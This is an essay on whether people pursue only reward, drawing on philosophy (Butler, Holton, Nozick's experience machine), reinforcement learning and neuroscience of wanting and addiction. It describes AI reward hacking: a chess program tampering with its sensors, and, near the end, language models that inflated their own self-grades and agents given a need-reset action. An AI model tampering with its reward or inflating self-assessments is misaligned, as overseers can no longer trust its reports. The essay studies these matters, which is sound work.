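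The model provides little evidence about whether people want only reward, because almost anything can be an attribute. In *Finding the "self" in self-regulation* (2017), Berkman, Livingston and Kahn count a person's core values and group loyalties as attributes. If Paul's loyalty to his friend is an attribute, the model can represent his choice whether he cares about the friend or only about how loyalty makes him feel. Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues concede that the variety of possible attributes makes behaviour hard to predict.

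### Is willpower a separate capacity?

In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie observed that all 26 of his critics had assumed that people choose by comparing options on a common scale of reward. The philosopher Richard Holton rejects the idea that the strength of competing motives settles every choice. Henden's *What is Self-Control?* (2008) describes Holton as an exception to a widespread opinion among philosophers that willpower is just the strength of desires and intentions.

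In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires they expect to have later, and willpower as the capacity to keep that resolution, mainly by refusing to reconsider it. Irene can remind herself that she has resolved to practise, and why, without reconsidering it. If she reconsiders with the button in front of her, she is likely to give in to the desire to press it.

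Holton finds support in Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could get one cookie by ringing a bell, or two cookies by waiting for an adult to return. They were worse at waiting when they could see either reward. Those who managed to wait often covered their eyes or sang to themselves, and one took a nap. Holton thinks that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider whether to wait.

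He has several objections to explanations like Ainslie's. He takes them to require a smoker to believe both that refusing this cigarette means giving up for good and that smoking it means never giving up. Smokers have good reason to doubt the second belief, since many people succeed only after several attempts. But Irene's example shows that the theory doesn't require such strong beliefs. She needs only to believe that practising tonight makes practising later sufficiently more likely, though the required increase of 56 percentage points is a lot to expect from one evening.

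Holton's main objection is that resisting feels like a struggle. If people kept resolutions only because a stronger desire won, he argues, keeping one should feel like choosing from an attractive menu, and breaking one should not bring shame. Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues reply that the sense of conflict may come from attention moving back and forth between an option that seems virtuous and one that seems shameful. The effort may be a drawback that the person weighs with the other considerations. A feeling of struggle is therefore weak evidence for a separate faculty of willpower.

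Holton also compares willpower to a muscle that tires with use and grows stronger with training. The evidence for this comparison has weakened since he wrote. Ainslie reports that expecting a demanding task reduces people's self-control as much as doing one, which literal exhaustion can't explain. Attempts to repeat the original experiments with corrections for bias have found a small effect or none, although researchers still dispute the methods. Holton's observation that reformed alcoholics relapse more often when tired, anxious or depressed does not depend on those experiments. He thinks such states weaken all of a person's resolutions at once, as they would if one faculty upheld them all. A reward theorist can answer that in these states every kind of effort needs a larger reward to be worthwhile.

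Better evidence for Holton comes from experiments on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. According to Ainslie, disrupting it with magnetic stimulation made people choose immediate rewards more often, even though they valued the options just as before. Something besides those values must have affected the choice, but it need not have been a separate will. *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* attributes the region's activity to weighing options. Disrupting that process could change what people chose without changing how much they valued each option.

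Even if willpower is a separate capacity, it may still serve reward. Holton is right that nobody acquires an ability just by wanting it, and two people who value the button equally may differ in how well they can keep their minds off it. But we also need to know why a person uses the ability. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises a related objection to Holton's later theory, in which a resolution includes a second intention not to let temptation change the first. Temptation could undermine the second intention as easily as the first. Ainslie answers that people keep to both because they expect to lose future reward if they don't.

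Holton holds that an intention can move someone after the desire behind it has gone, and against their current desires. Someone who resisted temptation this way would not be maximising discounted reward at that moment. They might still collect more reward over the year than someone who reweighed every temptation, because they would get 16 units instead of 5 each time they kept a resolution. A pure reward maximiser choosing a policy in advance would therefore have good reason to want this kind of will.

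Every resolution so far has protected a larger, later reward. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Self-Regulation* points out that people also need self-control in other conflicts, such as choosing between helping a friend move and relaxing at home. Paul expected less reward from sitting with his sick friend than from the button, even in the long run. Treating ten visits as a single policy only makes his expected loss ten times larger. A resolution to visit could explain how Paul resisted the button, but not why he made the resolution.

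## The view that people want things other than reward

The simplest explanation of Paul's resolution is that he wants his friend to have company. Other people might put the button down for other reasons. A father hears his daughter crying and wants her to be comforted. A woman has promised to feed a neighbour's cat and wants to keep her word. A man has an unopened letter from his doctor and wants to know the truth, though he expects it to make him miserable. If these people want these things for their own sake, and act on those desires even though they expect more reward from the button, none of them is a pure reward maximiser.

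Hedonists can agree that the father wants his daughter to be comforted, but they say he wants this only because it will please him or end his own distress. The dispute is about whether people want such things for their own sake.

### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), distinguished a person's general desire for their own happiness, which he called self-love, from their particular desires for food, honour, revenge or a friend's good. A person acting from self-love pursues outside things only as means to happiness, while a particular desire is for the thing itself. He argued that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure depends on already wanting the food itself.

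Friendship is a better example than food. When Paul's friend cheers up, Paul is pleased because he wanted his friend to cheer up. A stranger who didn't care about the friend could see the same change and feel very little. If Paul had only ever wanted his own pleasure, it is hard to see why his friend's cheering up would please him.

Butler went further and claimed that a person moved only by self-love could not be happy at all, since happiness consists in satisfying particular desires. This is too strong because, as Tilley (2018) points out in *Butler's Stone*, a cool breeze can please someone who had not wanted one. Brain stimulation, if pleasant, is an even clearer case, because it need not satisfy any earlier desire. But Butler needs only the weaker claim that some pleasures depend on an earlier desire for something other than the pleasure itself.

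Butler also anticipated the reply that Paul pleases himself by satisfying his desire, because the desire is his own. He grants this, but says that if it were enough to make an action selfish, every action would be selfish, and we would need new words to distinguish someone who coolly works out their own advantage from someone who ruins themselves to help a friend. He makes the same point about someone who ruins themselves to harm an enemy, which shows that a desire for something other than one's own pleasure need not be kind.

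Even so, Butler's argument does not refute hedonism. Sober (1992) objected that its premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Suppose a man takes up birdwatching because he has heard that spotting a rare bird gives great pleasure, and he soon longs to see a bittern. When he finally sees one, he is delighted because he had longed to see it. His pleasure came from satisfying a desire for something other than pleasure, as Butler says, but he acquired that desire because he expected pleasure from it.

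The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that nobody can expect a kind deed to gratify them unless they already want to do it, because it would not gratify them without that desire. Tilley answers that we can expect pleasure from something we do not yet want if somebody we trust recommends it or it resembles things that have pleased us before.

Tilley thinks Butler's premise is still valuable because it undercuts a common reason for believing in hedonism. People notice that getting what they want usually pleases them, and they infer that they wanted pleasure all along. If Butler is right, satisfying the desire often explains the pleasure by itself, however the desire arose. Paul's happiness at his friend's bedside is then no evidence that he went there to be happy.

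Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson later looked for a better argument in evolution. In their 1998 book, they asked what motives natural selection would have given parents. Parents could have evolved to want their children's welfare for its own sake, or to want only their own pleasure and to find childcare pleasant. As Garson reports the argument, the first design was just as available to evolution, would use no more energy, and would produce better parents.

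The last claim is based on reliability. Suppose a child's distress also distresses the parent 95 times in 100. A parent moved only by their own distress would do nothing the other five times. If a direct desire for the child's welfare also worked 95 times in 100, and the two failed independently, a parent with both would fail to respond only once in 400 times. Garson finds this argument convincing. It does give us a reason to expect parents to have this direct desire, but natural selection might instead have made parental distress so dependable that a second motive would add little. Pain, for example, usually works well enough to keep us from injury.

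### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. Once inside, you would think you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. According to Kraut (2024), Nozick claims that we would not and should not choose to live this way, because we would be passive consumers of experience with no contact with the world.

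Philosophers mostly use the machine to argue about what is good for people. *The Desire Machine*, for example, treats it as the most important problem for hedonist theories of well-being. The argument about motive doesn't require a view about what is good for people. If you believe the machine would give you more pleasure than ordinary life and you still refuse to enter, the argument goes, you must want something besides pleasure.

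Nozick's experience machine is a better test than Paul's button in one respect. A hedonist can say that Paul left the button for the pleasures of friendship, which an electrode does not supply. The machine would supply them, including the whole afternoon at the bedside and his friend's gratitude, so if he refused it, it could only be because he wanted the real friend. But Nozick stipulated that other people could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after them. His machine therefore tests whether we want contact with reality. To test a father's concern for his daughter, we would have to ask whether he would enter a machine in which she seemed to be thriving, knowing that he would leave her outside with nobody to look after her.

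Most people researchers have asked say they would not enter Nozick's experience machine. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, reported that 84 per cent of the students he asked would not enter. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 77 per cent said no and 13 per cent said yes.

Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the question by asking small groups of American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all their lives by mistake and could now leave. Of those told nothing about the life outside, 46 per cent chose to stay, compared with 87 per cent of those told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison and half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

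If people simply wanted reality, far more of them would have chosen to leave the machine. De Brigard concluded that many people are attached to whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Suppose the machine appeals to someone 3 units more than reality does, but whichever life they have now gets a bonus of 5 units for being familiar. They will stay where they are, whether that is inside the machine or outside it. Familiarity aside, they prefer the machine, even though their refusal to enter it looks like a preference for reality.

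Combining the two surveys gives a very rough idea of how common this is. If everyone who would leave the machine would also refuse to enter it, then 54 per cent of people would choose reality whether they started inside or outside the machine, 16 per cent would choose the machine in both cases, and the remaining 30 per cent would stay where they started. These figures are only illustrative, because the surveys asked different people differently worded questions. They also don't show that the 54 per cent were giving up pleasure, since students who knew nothing about the life outside may have hoped it would be better. The prison version is a better test of that, and only 13 per cent chose to leave in that version.

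Later studies changed other features of the story. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, found that 29 per cent of people would enter the machine but 53 per cent would take a pill with similar effects, so some of the resistance is apparently to tanks and electrodes. Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and 55 per cent chose the machine for him. Choosing for a stranger removes most of the attachment to one's own life, but a person's view of what is best for a stranger is weak evidence of what motivates that person.

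Status quo bias weakens the argument about well-being more than the argument about motive. If people refuse the machine out of habit, their refusal is poor evidence that reality is good for them. But someone who turns down a life they expect to be much more pleasant, merely because they are used to this one, is still not maximising expected pleasure. The bias does make refusal weaker evidence that people want truth or real friends for their own sake, since someone who wants only pleasure might pursue it badly through inertia or fear of change. The surveys also asked people to imagine the choice and trust that the machine would work. They are modest evidence that many people want contact with reality, and weaker evidence of how much pleasure they would give up for it.

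### Desires that are made of reward

Morillo argued that nothing motivates us without a reward event. Suppose she is right, and the brain's reward system is at work whenever anybody wants anything. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory would lead us to expect this even if people want all sorts of things for their own sake.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory of desire and proposes a change to it. Desire is widely viewed as a disposition to act. One objection is the case of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, but who gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He does not seem to want the radios on. Arpaly and Schroeder say instead that to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. A reward, in their sense, is whatever sets off a certain kind of learning in the brain.

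On their account of that learning, roughly, the reward system compares expected reward with actual reward, and the difference is a learning signal. Suppose Paul's brain expects 3 units from a visit to his friend and receives 5. The signal is +2, and it makes him more likely to visit again. Once his brain has learned to expect 5, the signal falls to zero, although he wants the visits as much as ever, so his desire cannot be the signal itself. It is a lasting arrangement in his brain, by which representing his friend as comforted contributes to such signals. The arrangement persists while he sleeps, so he has the desire even then.

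On this theory, Paul's desire consists of the workings of his reward system, but what he wants is for his friend to be comfortable. Finding reward activity behind every choice would therefore not show that people always choose for the sake of reward.

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory would not show that people want things other than their own pleasure, because it would count a person as a hedonist if their brain treated only their own pleasure as a reward in its own right. Brain activity alone may not tell us whether someone is a hedonist in this sense. In a 1992 experiment that Pober describes, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light came on. At first their dopamine cells fired when the juice arrived, but after training the cells fired when the light came on instead. A burst of dopamine when Paul's friend smiles might therefore mean that Paul's brain treats the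 friend's comfort as a reward, or only that it has learned to treat the smile as a sign of pleasure to come.

Pober disagrees with Arpaly and Schroeder about which part of the system desires belong to. They identify a desire with the part that registers rewards when they arrive. Pober identifies it with the part that predicts reward, because desires have to move us before we get what we want. He gives the example of a man who loved a certain chocolate bar as a child and buys one years later. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he did not really want that bar for its own sake, but wanted a taste he wrongly believed it had. Pober thinks he plainly wanted the bar.

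Pober interprets the evidence on addiction as showing that the reward system consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. If Irene's button affects her in the same way, Arpaly and Schroeder would say that an inflated prediction is driving her to press it, and that she wants the stimulation less than her pressing suggests. Pober would say that the prediction is the desire, so she wants the stimulation as much as she seems to.

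### Maximising a signal and maximising a state of the world

Computer scientists have an exact way to distinguish someone who wants a friend comforted from someone who wants the reward that usually comes with it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define two agents, each of which takes one action. One of them chooses the action a with the highest expected signal:

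V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r

Here P(s | a) is the probability, by the agent's own lights, that the action will lead to the state of the world s. P(r | s) is the probability that the agent will then receive the signal r, and Σ means adding up over all the possible states and signals. The other agent chooses the action with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s)

The function u gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. The reward signal does not appear in u, so the agent gains nothing by raising the signal.

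Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess program that gets a signal of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If it maximises the signal and is clever enough, it will tamper with its sensors so that they always report a win. Tampering would be pointless for a program that maximises a function of the board, because it wouldn't improve the position.

Suppose Paul can visit his friend, stay at home with a book or press the button. If he visits, there is an 80 per cent chance that his friend will be comforted. If he doesn't, the chance is 10 per cent, because somebody else might drop in. Pressing the button produces a signal of 10 in Paul's brain, whatever happens to the friend. If he doesn't press it, the signal is 5 if the friend is comforted and 0 if not. Let u be 1 if the friend is comforted and 0 if not.

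| Option | Expected signal | Expected value of u |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | 4 | 0.8 |
| Book | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Button | 10 | 0.1 |

Without the button, both agents would visit, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. Once the button is available, the signal-maximiser presses it, while the other agent still visits. Everitt and Hutter note that only the signal-maximiser would enter Nozick's machine.

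The formula shows that an agent with no interest in its own reward can still be coherent, making consistent choices and weighing all its options on one scale. The common scale that Ainslie thinks all choice requires therefore need not be a scale of reward. But we can't tell from the mathematics which agent a person resembles. Your own pleasure is also part of the state of the world, so u could measure only that, and an agent with this u would press the button too.

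In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) thinks that he himself wants things other than reward. He says he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that the drug would change his motives, and he would stop valuing his health and his wife, as he does now. He judges the future by what he cares about now, and he wants to keep caring about those things, which is an example of what Harry Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires. However, this is only one man's report of his own motives, and a far-sighted reward maximiser would also have good reasons to avoid methamphetamine.

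It is also hard to say where u comes from. Nobody is born knowing everything worth wanting, and one of the main ways we find out is by how things feel. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider an agent that treats its signal as evidence of how good a state is. They prove that the simplest version values every action exactly as the signal-maximiser does, because it treats even a signal it has faked as evidence that things are going well. To prevent this, they rule out any action after which the agent predicts a different pattern of signals from the one its beliefs about value would lead it to expect. A person might reason in a similar way. Paul can take his pleasure at the bedside as a sign that the visit is worthwhile, but refuse to draw the same conclusion from the button, since he knows that the current would produce the feeling whatever else was happening.

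### Whether the father is only escaping a painful thought

A father who hears his daughter crying is distressed, and the thought of leaving her there is painful. A hedonist will say that he goes to her to get rid of this pain, as he might take a stone out of his shoe.

The pain is real, but it matters what it is about. Smithies imagines a person with a neural quirk who gets pleasant sensations in their toes whenever they imagine rain. This doesn't mean they want it to rain, because the pleasure isn't about the rain. Likewise, if thinking of his daughter merely gave the father a headache, he would have a reason to think of something else. But he is distressed that she is alone. Smithies defines desire by feelings like this one, yet he still says that we want many things besides pleasure for their own sake. On his theory, the painful thought is how the father feels his concern for his daughter,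 so it cannot be an alternative explanation to that concern.

The hedonist's explanation works only if the father's goal is relief, and then any other way of getting the same relief should suit him just as well. Suppose he could take a harmless pill that would make him forget, after one minute, that he had a daughter. The button gives him 10 units of reward a minute, his distress takes away 7, and going to her would give him 4. If he takes the pill and keeps pressing, he gets 3 units in the first minute and 10 in each later minute, or 593 in an hour. Going to her would give him 240, so a pure reward maximiser would take the pill.

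It is hard to believe that many fathers would take the pill. The hedonist can reply that the thought of taking it is more painful than the distress the father already feels. But that pain would last only a minute, so it would have to be more than fifty times as bad as his existing distress to make refusing the better choice. Perhaps it is for some fathers, but, as with Paul's guilt, the hedonist would need evidence of it apart from their refusal. The hedonist could also adopt Carruthers's theory and say that the father avoids whatever feels worst to contemplate now, but would then again be giving up the claim that the father maximises expected reward.

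The psychologist C. Daniel Batson ran experiments on a less extreme version of this choice. He let people who were watching someone in distress help or leave. Those who felt strong empathy tended to help even when leaving was easy, which suggests that they were not just trying to escape an unpleasant sight. Sober and Wilson were not persuaded, because people might have helped to avoid the guilt they expected to feel if they left. Batson replied in *Unto Others: A Service... and a Disservice* (2000) that earlier experiments had ruled out the egoistic explanations they offered, and that he knew of no plausible one left. An experimenter who could offer people the chance to forget the episode would have a stronger test, because forgetting would remove guilt as well as distress. Studies in which people never learn whether their help worked come closer to that test.

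The father's distress may still help explain what he does. If he felt nothing at the thought of his daughter crying, he might stay in his chair, and over the years he might stop caring about her altogether. The feeling would then help cause his action and sustain his concern, even though he was not seeking relief. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* makes a similar suggestion about Nozick's machine. He accepts that people want to stay in touch with reality and argues that this desire is so strong because acting on it has generally made them happier.

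## The view that reward trains desires without being their object

If Silverstein is right, a desire can be strong because of the happiness it has brought and still be a desire for something else. The third view about people like Nora, Paul and Irene is that this is true of most of what they want. Past rewards shaped their desires, but when they act they want a friend's company, a good rehearsal or the button itself, not the reward. The reward that follows makes them more or less likely to do the same again. The argument for this view is based on how learning from reward works.

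### Learning from prediction errors

According to a widely held theory, the brain learns from reward by a rule that computer scientists call temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward will follow from each situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are what the move turned out to be worth: the reward received plus the estimate for the new situation, discounted by γ. The last term is what the learner had expected. It then corrects its estimate by a fraction α (alpha) of the error, where α is the learning rate:

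V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

A positive error also makes the learner more likely to repeat what it just did, and a negative error makes it less likely.

Suppose Nora walks through a doorway to reach her button, presses it once for 10 units of reward, and leaves. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9, and let all her estimates start at zero.

| Visit | Error at the doorway | Error at the press | New value of the doorway | New value of the button |
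|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| Third | 1.62 | 8.1 | 0.25 | 2.71 |
| After very many | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

On the second visit, the doorway leads to a place she now values at 1, so the doorway gains a little value too. Eventually it attracts her, though she has never received a reward there, and by then the errors have disappeared.

The reward enters the rule only after an act. Suppose Paul has never pressed his button, and reading a book has a learned value of 3 for him. Pressing still has a learned value of zero, whether the button would give him 10 units or 10,000, so he reads. If he pressed it once by accident and received 10 units, the learned value of pressing would rise only to 1 at a learning rate of 0.1. He would have to press four times before it exceeded the value of reading. With a learning rate above 0.3, one press would be enough.

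A pure reward maximiser in Paul's place would press the button as soon as it believed this was the best source of reward, whereas an agent that consults only its trained values could have the same belief and go on reading.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training by reward does not generally produce agents that pursue reward. He writes about artificial agents but often illustrates his points with people. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

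In one example, you go for pizza with friends after work. The first bite is rewarding, and your brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thought that it would be fun to see your friends or that the pizza shop is nearby. Your brain has no thought about reward to strengthen if you weren't thinking about reward. If you had been thinking that the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, your brain would strengthen that thought, and you might gradually come to care about reward for its own sake.

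Turner argues that a process that selects for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. He also points out that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes without producing people whose main aim is to do so.

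Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms arrive at the reward-maximising policy, but the proofs assume that the learner takes every situation into account. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would bring 1,000 units of reward and is 100 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an algorithm that carried this value back one step at a time would eventually value setting out for the drug at 366 units, and the agent would leave at once. People don't learn this way. They never try most of their options, and they avoid some because they foresee the result. Turner suggests that this is why people usually don't stimulate their own reward systems. Someone who has learned to care about dogs, for example, can foresee that doing so would make them stop caring about dogs.

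His argument has limits as an account of people. In a note added in 2023, he restricted it to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan, and people do plan. He also accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure counts as reward, which he doubts, those people are behaving like reward optimisers, at least in that choice.

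Turner's account also allows for a pure reward maximiser. Someone who had chosen everything since childhood by how good it would feel might have strengthened that concern until little else motivated them. Whether Nora is such a person depends on her history, not just on the learning rule.

### Byrnes on declining the electrode

Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, extends the argument to agents that plan. He divides such an agent into a planner with desires and a simple process that edits those desires. If the planner's desire for something was 10 and it brought a reward of −5, the process reduces that desire. The process doesn't understand the world, so it may just attribute the reward to whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. Together, the two tend to bring desires into line with reward, but the planner compares plans using its current desires.

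A planner can therefore know about a source of reward without wanting it. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating sweets predicts a reward, and finds out years later that signals in the brain predict it just as well. Because the sweets already predict the reward correctly, there is no prediction error to attach a desire to the brain signals. Similarly, Paul could read everything known about dopamine without coming to want it instead of his friend's company.

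In a forum discussion, *AGI and Wireheading*, Byrnes applies this view to himself. He says that if he had a machine that could rewire his brain, he would not turn his pleasure up to the maximum. He would probably try to become more the kind of person he wants to be, or be too scared to use the machine. He knows that direct stimulation would be hugely rewarding, but his brain has no record of having been rewarded for it. The idea has some appeal because he is generally attracted to feeling good, but he thinks that concern about neglecting his family could outweigh it.

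Byrnes expects a single use of the electrode to change what a person wants, because the brain would then connect the reward with the plan to stimulate itself, and that plan would keep coming to mind. Someone addicted to the electrode might be as horrified at the thought of giving it up for a family as someone with a family would be at the thought of neglecting them for it.

Another participant in the discussion objected that Byrnes refuses only because society has taught him to disapprove. That may be true, but it fits Byrnes's account, since disapproval can be a trained desire too. A hedonist has a better reply: Byrnes finds the idea of neglecting his family unpleasant now, and avoids it for that reason. This is close to Carruthers's theory. Byrnes and Carruthers agree that people choose by their reaction to an option at the moment of choice, and that this reaction can differ from how much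 reward they expect. They disagree about whether the reaction is always some degree of pleasure.

### Refusing and stopping

On this account, refusing the button before trying it should be easier than stopping afterwards. Suppose Irene's general wish to feel good initially gives the button a pull of 2, and her music has a pull of 6, so she can refuse without any effort of will. After many presses the button has a pull of 10. Her music matters to her as much as before, with a pull of 6, so she now needs a resolution, a rule or some other motive worth more than 4 to leave the button alone.

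People's present desires protect them from coming to want self-stimulation only as long as those desires keep them from pressing the button. *Two notions of a goal* observes that some artificial agents stop learning after training, whereas people keep learning while they pursue their goals. Even if Irene tried the button out of curiosity, with no desire for reward, each press would train her to want to press it again.

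Stopping is harder than refusing, but this does not show that the trained-desire view is correct. Becker and Murphy's far-sighted planner also finds quitting painful, because past consumption makes another dose more attractive. The theories differ more clearly about the effect of information. A pure maximiser who has never pressed the button may have to change its plan if it learns that the button gives ten times as much reward as it had thought. The same news would make pressing more appealing to someone moved by trained desires only through their general wish to feel good.

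Suppose Nora already presses the button, and then the current is turned off and she knows it. A pure reward maximiser would stop at once, unless it had some other reason to press. If Nora's pressing depended only on its trained value, she would go on until unrewarded presses had lowered that value enough. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take 12 presses for the value to fall from 10 to below 3, the value of a good book. Olds's first rat pressed about seven more times after he cut the current, but it could find out that the current was off only by pressing. If Nora kept pressing a button she knew was dead, it would be hard to argue that she was doing it to get reward.

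### An error that learning cannot cancel

In ordinary learning, the error shrinks as the learner comes to expect the reward. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modelled what would happen if a drug prevented this. He started from the hypothesis that dopamine carries the prediction error. Addictive drugs can raise dopamine by acting on the brain directly, so in his model a drug adds an amount D to the error that no expectation can cancel. For a single act that nothing of value follows, the rule becomes

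δ = max(r − V + D, D)

The error is the larger of the two quantities in brackets, so it never falls below D. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, r is 10 and D is 2.

| Number of presses | Learned value without D | Learned value with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 18 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 26.6 |

With D, the value passes 10 on the eighteenth press and then rises by 0.2 with each press, without limit. If the drug had just been a larger reward, worth 12 instead of 10, the value would have levelled off at 12.

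An agent like this can fail to maximise reward because of the way it learns from reward. After 43 presses, for example, it values the button at 15.2, so when an alternative worth 15 units comes along, it keeps pressing for 10. If Irene's button worked this way, her relapses would show how strongly past stimulation had trained her, not that the button was her best source of reward.

The model could be tested using an effect psychologists call blocking. When a tone already predicts food perfectly, an animal learns little about a light added to the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. But if cocaine always produced an error of at least 2, the light would gain value every time it accompanied the drug, and blocking should not occur.

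Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with rats that worked for cocaine. They found blocking, since rats that already had one signal for the drug learned much less about a second signal than rats without that training. This is good evidence against the idea that learning can never cancel the error, at least for cocaine in those conditions. It also lends some support to Byrnes's point about the sweets, which is an instance of blocking. The drug could still inflate the error for a time, and an animal could still learn to overvalue the drug, but only up to a limit.

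Brain stimulation seems to fit Redish's model even less well. Garris and colleagues found no dopamine outside the cells during practised self-stimulation, so it is doubtful that the current keeps adding a fixed amount to a dopamine error. Rats with experience of stimulation also chose sugar instead when the current was weak. If the value of stimulation had been growing without limit, they should eventually have preferred even a weak current to any amount of sugar.

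### Wanting without pleasure

A trained pull towards the button need not come with pleasure. Berridge's evidence that this pull, or "wanting", can vary independently of enjoyment comes mostly from rats' facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, so experimenters can estimate how much a rat likes a taste without measuring how hard it will work to get it.

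In experiments that Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stopped eating on their own and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. In later work, mice with a mutation that left them with extra dopamine went after sugar more eagerly, but their faces showed no more enjoyment of it. Signs of enjoyment did increase when experimenters injected certain small sites in the brain with drugs that act like the brain's own opioids.

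A 1991 experiment is closer to the case of the button. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat by stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a region where many rats will also stimulate themselves. The rats didn't lick their lips more at sugar while the current was on, and if anything they showed more signs of dislike. This suggests that the current didn't make them eat by making food taste better.

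Facial reactions are only indirect evidence of what a rat feels, and wanting and enjoyment may be less separate in people. In a 2019 experiment by Laura Ferreri and colleagues, a drug that raises dopamine increased people's enjoyment of music, and a drug that blocks dopamine reduced it. Dopamine may therefore contribute to some human pleasures. Even so, we could not infer pleasure from pressing, because a person could still want the stimulation more than they enjoy it.

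How hard an animal works for something can be a poor guide to what it prefers. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes an experiment in which rats had to work harder for each successive reward. When the experimenters made them wait ten minutes after every reward, the rats worked far less for cocaine but about as hard as before for sweetened water. Cocaine already in the body probably stimulates activity, so rats that take it in quick succession work harder than its value to them would explain.

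Suppose that pressing has a pull of 10 for Nora but gives her only 2 units of pleasure a minute, while an evening with friends has a pull of 4 and would give her 5 a minute. She follows the stronger pull and gets 180 fewer units of pleasure an hour than she would with her friends. Berridge has suggested that B-19, a patient who pressed his own button many hundreds of times, may have felt less pleasure than his pressing suggested. If Nora is like this, she is not maximising pleasure even while she does nothing but press.

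Wanting also depends on more than past reward. In a 2013 experiment, Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, taught rats that a lever appeared before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then made the rats severely salt-deficient. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted salt while deficient, even though its trained value should still have been negative. Byrnes allows for such cases with a second stage, in which the brain predicts that a plan will involve salt and then weighs that prediction by how much salt the body needs now. So someone who has never pressed the button might sometimes find it hard to refuse, for example if they were in great pain and expected it to bring relief.

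### Learning agents that control their own reward

Two recent experiments gave artificial learners control over their own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models on sentiment classification, arithmetic and summarising news articles. The models answered each question and then graded their own answer. In one condition the grade was the reward, so a model could get full reward for a bad answer by giving it full marks.

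The models learned to inflate the grades they gave themselves. On summaries, their grades exceeded the measured quality of their work by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The excess was still about 0.55 when an outside measure set the reward, so some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. One model still got three quarters of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, which suggests that a model can inflate its reward without giving up the task.

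These models behaved as the prediction-error account would lead us to expect of someone who has already pressed the button. They had to give a grade in every round, and training reinforced the high ones. We can't tell from the experiment whether they wanted reward or had only acquired a habit of writing high numbers. They also had no chance to decline the button before using it, as Byrnes says he would.

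*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) used a reward of the kind Keramati and Gutkin proposed. The agents had three artificial needs, and got reward for reducing them and for completing a task, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents without this action mastered the key-and-door task in 71 of 80 training runs, compared with only 2 of 80 for agents that had it.

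Almost all the agents that failed had never learned the task, so this was not a preference for the button. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and they earned about 0.7. Each need began at 0.5, and the drive was the sum of their squares, or 0.75, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 per episode from reducing needs, however often it pressed. Metoyer calculated that an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing once or twice and also completing the task. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1 units, agents mastered the task in all 20 runs.

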